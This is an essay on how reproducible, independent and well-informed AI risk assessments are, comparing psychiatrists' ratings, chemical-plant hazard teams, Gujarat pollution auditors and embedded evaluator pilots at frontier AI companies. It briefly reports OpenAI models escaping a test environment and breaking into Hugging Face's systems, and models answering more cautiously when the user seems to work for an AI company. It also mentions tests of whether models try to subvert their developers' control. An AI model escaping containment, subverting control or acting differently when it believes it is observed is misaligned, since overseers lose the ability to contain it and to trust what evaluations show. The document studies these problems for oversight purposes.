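More training and clearer instructions help more when raters misunderstand the scale than when they understand it but want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They used a detailed five-point scale for each of eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences.

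The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, where values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. It was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. The ratings for these two factors correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists probably weren't judging them separately. An assessor who multiplied them to get a risk score might be counting one overall impression twice.

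Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when the cases are similar, which may explain part of these results. Similarity doesn't explain the pattern on "boundaries", the factor for how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first had rated 2. Alpha was −0.203, so agreement was lower than chance would predict.

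In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible in psychiatric practice. The psychiatrists' average marks for boundaries were 2.1 and 3.8, and the midpoint of about 3 corresponds to a standard that neither holds.

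The experts also disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, where mistakes could do more harm, than about responses on attention-deficit disorder. A clinic choosing a chatbot should ask for each expert's ratings and reasons, since an average alone wouldn't show that the experts disagreed. It should then decide for itself whether it wants an explicit reminder.

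### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Chemical engineers have tested whether separate teams reach the same probabilities. In a European exercise from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams analysed the same major hazards. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly, but that the sources of the differences could not be traced in enough detail. The ASSURANCE project, from 1998 to 2001, was meant to trace them. Its organisers divided the work into phases and held workshops between them, so that a misunderstanding in one phase would not carry over into the next.

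*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results of seven teams at each stage of assessing the same real ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. The teams came from research institutes, companies, a university and a government agency. They got the same documents, visited the site once, and saw the answers to one another's questions.

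The first stage, finding the hazards, went fairly well. The teams used different methods and their scenarios differed a lot in detail, but every team identified the most important events. However, they meant different things by terms such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event".

Next, the teams had to estimate how often each accident would happen. One team only counted how many independent things had to go wrong. The other teams' estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000, so the organisers gave everyone the same basic assumptions and asked for new estimates. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

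| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, most of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how much pipe was in use and for how long. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year and estimated two ruptures in 100 million years. Another assumed 900 metres in use all year and estimated 1.7 in 10,000 years. Their failure rates per metre differed only by a factor of about two. When all the teams assumed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, their estimates nearly agreed.

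Shared assumptions helped much less with the unloading arm for trucks. One team had split the arm's failure into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a faulty connection. Published data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team guessed how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without that team, the highest estimate would be only 40 times the lowest. But that team might have been closest to the truth, if trucks do sometimes move while unloading.

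Lauridsen and colleagues say the spread after this step was mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck arm as the exception, but their own figures for the ship arm and the truck's tank are also outside that range. The spread for the truck's tank even grew, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. The other causes of the spread they list include different databases, different choices from the same database, and different views about which kinds of failure to count.

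The teams also disagreed about how far a dangerous cloud would travel. If a ship's tank spilled ammonia onto water, they expected from 8% to 60% of it to evaporate. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres in one kind of weather, and from 65 to 10,000 metres in less favourable weather. For the refrigerated tank, the teams mainly disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues ranked the definition of the scenario as the most important of the sources of uncertainty they graded.

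At the last stage, the comparison of decisions, all six teams that calculated the risk of accidents with many deaths found it above the Dutch limit. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, against a limit of 10. The risk was high enough for the teams to agree despite this spread, partly because the organisers had invented a dense population near the plant. They would not have agreed on where to forbid housing. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the zone of lethal effects extended 570 metres in one team's analysis and 3,800 metres in another's.

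The teams agreed more on rankings than on numbers. In the first round, every team that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The team that counted independent failures ranked it among the most likely, because the accident required so few failures and the team's method ignored how unlikely each one was.

An AI assessment has the same weak points. "The model helps someone carry out a cyberattack" is as ambiguous as "catastrophic rupture" until someone specifies the attacker, the target and what counts as help. The estimate also depends on the assumed number of attackers and the hours an AI agent runs, just as the engineers' estimates depended on the length of the pipe. AI assessors also lack published failure rates like those for pipes and tanks, so separate teams are unlikely to agree more closely than these engineers did.

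A team's own error range is a poor guide to how much its estimate would differ from another team's. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. Someone with a single assessment should therefore expect a second team's estimate to fall outside the first team's range fairly often.

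### Ways to make assessors agree

The ammonia exercise suggests that the easiest remedy is to define each scenario precisely and give every team the same facts about the system. This removes unwanted disagreements, but it can't show whether the shared facts are right. If every team had used the wrong length of pipe, their estimates would have agreed just as well.

A stricter remedy is to set the whole procedure in advance. In the framework of Huang and colleagues, a computer turns the control scores into risk levels, so the same scores always give the same result. The researchers also proved that strengthening a control never raises the calculated risk. This guarantee is useful, but it concerns the rules and doesn't show that the risk levels match how easy a real attack would be.

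Some of the framework's consistency comes from leaving information out. An assessor who finds no evidence of a control in the permitted files scores it 0, so a well-protected project with poor public documentation gets the same score as an unprotected one. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues also set the impact of every attack on every project to 2 out of 3, because public files don't show how anyone uses the software. Two teams following that rule would agree on impact without having assessed it. For real assessments, the researchers want the system's owner to supply or confirm the impact levels, which makes the result more informative but reintroduces judgement.

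In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) want to replace as much judgement as possible with facts that anyone can check. They list 64 factors, such as the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone has tested the system for bias. As a rule of thumb, a risk starts at level 1 of 5 and goes up one level for each factor that applies. A system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable would score at least 4 for the impact of a data leak.

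Two assessors can check facts like these more easily than a general impression of "high impact". They could still disagree about how many users count as "many". Counting also gives every factor the same weight, so a system with three minor problems gets a 4 and one with a single very serious problem gets a 2. Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the result, but two assessors may adjust it differently.

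The formula they suggest for the overall score has a worse problem. It multiplies likelihood by impact by (1 − control effectiveness/5), with all three rated from 1 to 5. If the controls get a 5, the score is zero even when likelihood and impact are both 5. Two teams that both gave the controls a 5 would therefore agree that there was no risk. The paper acknowledges that its framework still needs testing in real organisations.

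Language models can also replace the human experts. Barrett and colleagues propose this for estimating the probabilities in safety cases. They adapt the Delphi method, in which panellists make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, by making every panellist a language model. They consider the method reproducible and potentially more transparent than a human panel, and think it deserves further investigation. Another team can run the same prompts again and read all the answers, but nobody can rerun a workshop with the same people in the same state of mind.

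Even so, the same model with the same prompts doesn't always give the same answer. In the rheumatology experiment, the model changed its risk rating for seven of the 57 plans, even though the settings were meant to minimise random variation. A bigger concern is that panellists based on one model share its training and probably many of its mistakes. Averaging the estimates of five experts whose errors are independent reduces the typical error by 55%. If their errors correlate at 0.9, averaging reduces it by only 4%, although the five estimates will look reassuringly close together.

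When SaferAI's researchers compared such a panel with human experts on ransomware, their probabilities were close, but the panel's estimates of quantities were often far lower. Running the panel again would probably have reproduced that gap. A better check is to use models from several developers, reword the questions and change the order of the evidence. If these changes move the estimate by a factor of ten, agreement within the original panel was weak evidence for it.

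All of these remedies need a test of whether the agreed result changes when the risk does. Assessors could apply the method to two versions of a system that differ in a way everyone considers important, such as a chatbot with and without write access to a student database. If every team gives both versions the same rating, the method is reproducible but useless for choosing between them.

### How much reproducibility to demand

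Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different teams may not get the same estimates from their method, but hold that the estimates can still be useful. The ammonia exercise partly supports this view. The teams found the same main hazards and mostly agreed on which accidents were least likely, which is enough to decide what to inspect first. Comparing their work also exposed assumptions, such as the length of the pipe, that someone could then correct. A decision-maker who rejects every estimate that another team might not reproduce would still have to decide, probably from an executive's intuition, which is no more reproducible.

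A regulator has good reasons to want different teams to reach the same result. If two companies have equally risky models but only one passes, because its assessors were more optimistic, the regulator has treated them unequally. It also has to give the company that failed a reason that someone else can check. European chemical regulators have faced this problem for decades. The law requires plants with dangerous substances to submit a risk analysis, and Markert and colleagues thought it was in Europe's interest to make these analyses as uniform as possible.

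Poor reproducibility also gives companies a way to cheat, even if every team they hire is honest. Suppose many teams could assess a model, and about two thirds of their estimates would be within a factor of five of the median. A company that commissioned five assessments and submitted only the lowest would typically report a risk six or seven times lower than the median.

Whether a difference between two teams' estimates changes a decision depends on the threshold. Suppose one team estimates a yearly probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a serious accident, and another estimates 8 × 10⁻⁴, about 27 times as much. If the threshold is 10⁻³, both estimates are low enough to allow the release. If it is 10⁻⁴, only the first is. A regulator that used the higher threshold but required a tenfold safety margin would also get conflicting answers, because the margin lowers the limit to 10⁻⁴.

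With the same spread of estimates as in the example of the five assessments, two randomly chosen teams would disagree about the decision half the time if the median estimate equaled the threshold, about 14% of the time if it were a tenth of the threshold, and less than 1% of the time if it were a hundredth. It therefore makes more sense for a regulator to demand reproducible decisions than reproducible probabilities, because even a rough method can produce consistent decisions when the median is far from the threshold.

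The EU Code's reproducibility requirement covers model evaluations, which is a reasonable minimum because test scores are the easiest results to reproduce. For the rest of the assessment, a regulator could define the main scenarios itself, require companies to disclose every assessment they commission, and pay for a second team only when the first result is near the threshold. Wisakanto and colleagues are right about developers deciding what to fix first, and about most adopters, who can limit how they use a system. Their position is much weaker for a regulator that must approve or reject a model near the threshold.

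If the second team's answer is 8 × 10⁻⁴ and the threshold is 10⁻⁴, averaging the two estimates would hide the disagreement. The teams should compare their assumptions step by step, as the engineers did. They may find that one counted ten groups of attackers and the other 200, and further research might settle which count is closer. Or they may find that they disagree about what counts as a serious accident, as the psychiatrists disagreed about what a chatbot owes its users. The regulator then has to choose a definition, explain the choice publicly and apply the definition to every company.

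## Judging the assessors' competence, independence and access

A regulator can sometimes pay for a second team. Most readers of a risk assessment can't, and they can't rerun the tests or question the testers either. A hospital manager who reads that outside experts rated a model's risk "low" has to take their word for it, much as a patient takes a radiologist's word about an X-ray. But she can find out who the experts were and what conditions they worked under. She could ask, in this order:

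1. Who chose the assessor, and who paid?
2. Who decided what the assessor would examine?
3. What access did the assessor get?
4. Who could edit the report or block its publication?
5. What happened after the assessor found a problem?

A bad answer to an early question on the list limits the value of good answers to later ones. For example, the right to publish everything is of little use if the developer let the assessor examine only harmless topics.

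These questions don't test competence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. The hospital manager can hardly check that, but she can look at the assessor's record. Flaws that the assessor found and a developer then confirmed are better evidence of competence than a list of degrees. A long run of clean reports is ambiguous, because the systems may have been sound or the assessor may be bad at finding faults. A developer could help settle this by planting some flaws, as SaferAI's researchers did with their reviewer, and publishing how many the assessor caught.

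### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest causal evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system and left the other 240 under the old one.

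In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and even if every reported violation was real, 52 of those 93 (56%) were over the limit. A pass was therefore very weak evidence that a plant complied, since it lowered the chance that the plant was over the limit by at most three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

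The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, about 20% of the plants that passed would be over the limit instead of 56%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings.

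The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

For AI, the experiment is probably a good guide to the direction of the bias but not its size. A developer that picks its assessor and can drop it next year has much the same power over it as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor. Money may matter less, since some AI evaluators refuse payment. But evaluators need access to frontier models to study them, and a developer can decline to renew access as easily as a contract. A reader should therefore ask who could end the relationship as well as who paid.

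Parts of the reform would be hard to copy for AI. Technicians can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring it again, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. A second team could rerun one in five of an assessor's tests, which would expose invented scores but not a choice of easy tests. Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors, and few organisations are qualified to assess frontier AI. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, which is probably why the plants cleaned up. A developer that invites assessors in voluntarily has less reason to fear what they write.

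### How much the assessor could see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The appropriate level of access depends on the claim the assessor has to check.

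| Access | What the assessor can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| The public version, through an API | How the model answers with its safeguards on | What it could do without them |
| A version without safeguards, including its written reasoning | What the model can do, and some signs that it recognises a test | Abilities it hides without mentioning them |
| The model's internals, such as its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Whether it has abilities or aims that its answers don't reveal | How it came to have them |
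| Versions saved during training, and the training records | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour that later became invisible | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Live internal systems, documents and staff | Whether safeguards run as described and who responds to an alarm | What staff don't know or won't discuss |

Most outside evaluators have so far tested models through an API before release, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI. An evaluator with only that access would probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, because it affected contractors' conversations.

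Testing the finished model can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

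In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned two days on site but needed six. They still could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

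Both engagements were useful, but neither could support a general claim that the company manages its risks well. A reader who sees "METR assessed Anthropic's monitoring" should take into account that one person spent three weeks assessing some of the systems.

### From the September promises to the November terms

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI and proposed that outside evaluators working within the companies verify it. Anthropic would indefinitely give an outside team desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. The team could publish its findings, and Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding it merely disliked. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access", and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed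 general support.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more evaluation, but they also know where such arrangements go wrong. The letter lets developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The experience in Gujarat suggests this isn't enough, because an auditor on an ordinary fee can still hope to be hired again the next year. The Forum's demand that evaluators keep their funding after unflattering findings addresses that problem more directly.

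Charnock and colleagues at GovAI want more than the Forum's minimum. Evaluators would stay permanently and examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, stating whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

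OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the pilot it announced on November 16. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). The table compares these terms with the Forum's conditions.

| Question | Conditions of the AI Evaluator Forum | Terms of Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment tied to findings | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs; OpenAI approves the staff |
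| Scope | Several organisations, covering a range of priority risks | Six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable assessments | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Full editorial control; redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
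| Adverse findings | No retaliation, and direct contact with the board | The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. A developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and OpenAI's own staff may already be using them. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, the board committee would know but customers and most regulators wouldn't. The ban is defensible because details of an unreleased model could help competitors, but a statement that the finding exists would reveal much less.

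Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, but it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers should look for that part of the report first.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, as Apollo describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company keep an accurate remark out of the report if the employee is the only source. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Another assessor, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models,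 will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less assurance than an audit.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

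Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The pilot gives evaluators far more access than an API would, but describing that access as employee-like overstates what the eventual reports can support.

### What companies did about adverse findings

A developer can give assessors generous access and then ignore what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looks for public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

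Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks by criteria they had set in advance. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company stated publicly that it was responding to that finding.

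The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because companies may fix a flaw quietly or announce the fix without crediting the people who found it. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. The researchers therefore conclude only that there is little public evidence of consistent responses.

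A downstream user, such as a bank, that reads about a serious flaw in a model it uses still can't assume that the developer has fixed it, even months later, and needs to ask. Governments have done little to help. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies. Charnock and colleagues propose a version in which a named senior employee answers for the developer's response, the developer publishes which recommendations it intends to adopt, and serious unresolved problems go to the board. Casper co-wrote both papers and signed the Forum's letter, so the same person contributed to both the evidence of the problem and the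 proposals for solving it. The figures don't depend on that, but a second team could usefully recode a sample of the findings, because deciding what is "proportionate" takes judgement.

### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects to recent promises of access because an evaluator can have a badge and a laptop and still learn nothing that bears on whether a model is safe. Chiodo, in the interview with Krywko, says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation had a related problem, with more material than they could read.

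Assessors with good access to a model may still get misleading results. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An embedded evaluator who appears to be an employee might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would.

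Apollo Research largely accepts the objection. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for instance, it will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. Readers can then check whether the evidence supports that claim, which they can't do if a report states only that evaluators "had extensive access".

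### Assessments that protect the developer

Outside assessment can also make matters worse. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

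OpenAI's pilot could mislead customers in a similar way without anyone intending it. Its first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A hospital will learn almost nothing from them about whether a model gets drug doses right, yet a salesperson could truthfully say that four outside organisations had assessed the company. The hospital manager's question about scope is the best protection against this.

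Bogen also signed the Forum's letter, so the warning is about bad design, not outside assessment itself. But some design problems have no solution without drawbacks. Evaluators who stay for years learn the systems well but also make friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them.

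Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, having off-site colleagues review their findings, and making evaluators wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. They point out that American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and examiners inside the largest banks. These precedents suggest that a long-term presence is workable, but those inspectors and examiners answer to a government agency and don't depend on the company's goodwill to keep their access.

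### Too few evaluators

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* states that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access to test rigorously. Meanwhile, demand for outside assessment is growing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption, and Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

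The shortage weakens independence as well as coverage. A regulator can't assign assessors at random if only three organisations can do the work, and an evaluator who leaves one developer can often find work only with its competitors. Sending staff to one company's offices also takes them away from testing other companies' models. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to bring in more evaluators over time, and suggest shared contract templates and methods to save effort until then.

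Evaluators are scarce, so they should probably spend their time on work that only they can do. A hospital can run its own trial of discharge summaries, but it can't inspect a developer's internal monitoring. A public fund, financed by a levy on developers, could pay for those inspections and decide which developer to inspect next. Even if the fund had only a few evaluators to choose from, this would copy the most important part of the Gujarat reform, which stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

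### Why not leave it to insiders?

The developer's own staff know the system far better than outside assessors do. They know which tests they rushed and which alarms everyone ignores, and they can follow a problem for months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the design of internal oversight has received comparatively little attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessments as a complement to the developer's own, for example to confirm that its testing methods work.

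METR's three weeks at Anthropic support the case for both inside knowledge and outside review. METR described one of the flaws it found as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider without inside help would probably have missed it. But Anthropic's staff had that knowledge and still missed the flaw, as well as the gap in the bioweapon filters. People who build a system tend to test for the failures they imagined while building it.

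Insiders also have more to lose from bad news. A reader can ask whether the internal assessors report to the board or to the executive who wants to launch the model, and whether their pay depends on the launch date. If they report to the board and have no stake in the launch, their detailed assessment may be more useful than a brief outside review through an API. If the launch team pays and manages them, the facts in their report are still useful, but someone else should decide whether they amount to "low" risk.

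## Making a decision when the estimate is imprecise

Even a competent, independent team with full access to a model may conclude only that the yearly probability of some harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Before asking for a single number, whoever receives that estimate should check whether the best choice differs between the two ends of the range.

### Does the choice change within the range?

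Suppose a harm has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 and would cost a company €10 billion. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost, so it is between €1 million and €100 million a year. A supplier offers a safeguard that would remove the risk for a yearly fee. On expected value, the safeguard is worth buying if the true probability is higher than the break-even probability, which is the fee divided by €10 billion.

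| Yearly fee | Break-even probability | Best choice on expected value | Most that a better estimate could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5 million | 0.00005 | Buy, at every probability in the range | Nothing |
| €20 million | 0.002 | Buy only if the probability is above 0.002 | About €8.9 million |
| €200 million | 0.02 | Don't buy, at any probability in the range | Nothing |

If the fee is €0.5 million or €200 million, the company can decide today. If it is €20 million, the choice depends on where the true value falls in the range, so a better estimate is worth paying for only in that case.

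The €8.9 million assumes that the true probability is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the range. The average probability is then about 0.00215 and the expected loss is €21.5 million, slightly more than the safeguard's €20 million price, so without further research the company should buy it. There is a 65% chance that the true probability is below 0.002. If the company learned that it was, it would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss averaging €6.3 million. Otherwise it would pay the €20 million. Learning the true probability would therefore reduce its average cost from €20 million to €11.1 million, a saving of €8.9 million.

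Nobody can sell perfect information about such a risk, but the company can get most of the benefit without it. A study that reliably showed only whether the probability was above or below 1 in 1,000 would be worth about €8 million. SaferAI's ransomware estimates cost $10,000, so even a fairly unreliable study could be worth much more than it costs if the company has time to wait for it.

Even the two easy decisions could be wrong, because the true probability may be outside the range. If the safeguard costs €0.5 million a year and the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the company would overpay by €0.4 million a year. If it costs €200 million a year and the true probability is 1 in 10, the expected loss is €1 billion a year, so declining the safeguard would cost the company €800 million a year more on average than buying it. Separate teams' estimates often fall outside each other's ranges,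 so before declining the safeguard at €200 million, the company should ask what could push the probability above 1 in 100. If a €10 billion loss would bankrupt the company, it might also reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their homes.

### Rules for a range that includes the break-even point

If the safeguard costs €20 million, the company could calculate the expected loss from a best guess, but the range supports several. The midpoint of the range is about 0.005, which gives an expected loss of €50 million and makes the safeguard worth buying. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.001, which gives an expected loss of €10 million, less than the safeguard's price. A company that makes hundreds of small decisions this way can expect many of its errors to cancel out, but a company that makes a single very large decision can't.

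A more cautious company could assume the highest probability in the range, 1 in 100. The expected loss is then €100 million, so it would pay up to that amount. This protects it against optimistic estimates but makes its spending depend on its most pessimistic adviser. If one expert raises the top of the range to 1 in 20, the most it would pay rises to €500 million, even if nobody else agrees.

The worst-case rule can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a company thinks the probability of an attack is somewhere between 20% and 80%. One contract pays €10 million if the attack happens, another pays €10 million if it doesn't, and each costs €4 million. In the worst case, each contract has an expected payout of only €2 million, so the company rejects both. Yet buying both would guarantee a profit of €2 million.

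Philosophers have developed decision rules that take account of how good the evidence is for different parts of a range. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed one in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). In one of their examples, a woman is considering bets on tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and thinks they are equally good, but she knows nothing about the players in another. She might give each player a 50% chance of winning in both matches and still sensibly be more willing to bet on the match she knows about.

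Under their rule, a decision-maker discards the probabilities that have too little evidence behind them and assumes the worst case among the rest. If there is good evidence for probabilities from 0.0003 to 0.0015 and only one speculative argument for anything higher, the worst remaining expected loss is €15 million. That is less than the €20 million cost of the safeguard, so the company declines it. The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. With a new technology, the evidence for a high probability may be thin only because nobody has looked for it.

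Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill (2017) suggest in *Climate Change Assessments* that the stakes should determine how much confidence a decision requires. They were writing about the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which state how likely something is and how confident the authors are. An assessor might have medium confidence in a range of 0.0005 to 0.0015, and high confidence only in the full range of 0.0001 to 0.01. A decision-maker would use the narrow range for a cheap, reversible choice and the wide one for a choice that could bankrupt the company.

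This matches how careful people already behave, but there is no formula for how much confidence a given stake requires. The rule also helps least when the stakes are highest, because the range is then widest and a company that assumes the worst within it will again pay up to €100 million.

If these rules give different answers, the choice between them depends on how cautious the company wants to be, and another study may not settle that. The company can sometimes avoid the problem by finding a different option. Suppose it could remove 80% of the risk for €3 million a year by limiting what the model can do. This would reduce the average expected loss from €21.5 million to €4.3 million, for a total cost of €7.3 million. That is less than the €11.1 million it could expect with the original safeguard and perfect information.

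### How a safety margin changes a decision

Regulators and developers often compare a risk estimate with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year and a developer estimates its new model's risk at 1 in 2,000. Without a safety margin, the model passes. But if only about two thirds of such estimates are within a factor of five of the truth, there is about a one in three chance that the true risk is above the threshold.

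The table shows how large the margin must be to reduce that chance. It assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low and the decision-maker has no other information. A margin of 14 means the estimate must be at most a fourteenth of the threshold.

| About two thirds of estimates are within | Margin for a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold | Margin for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
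| A factor of 2 of the truth | 3 | 5 |
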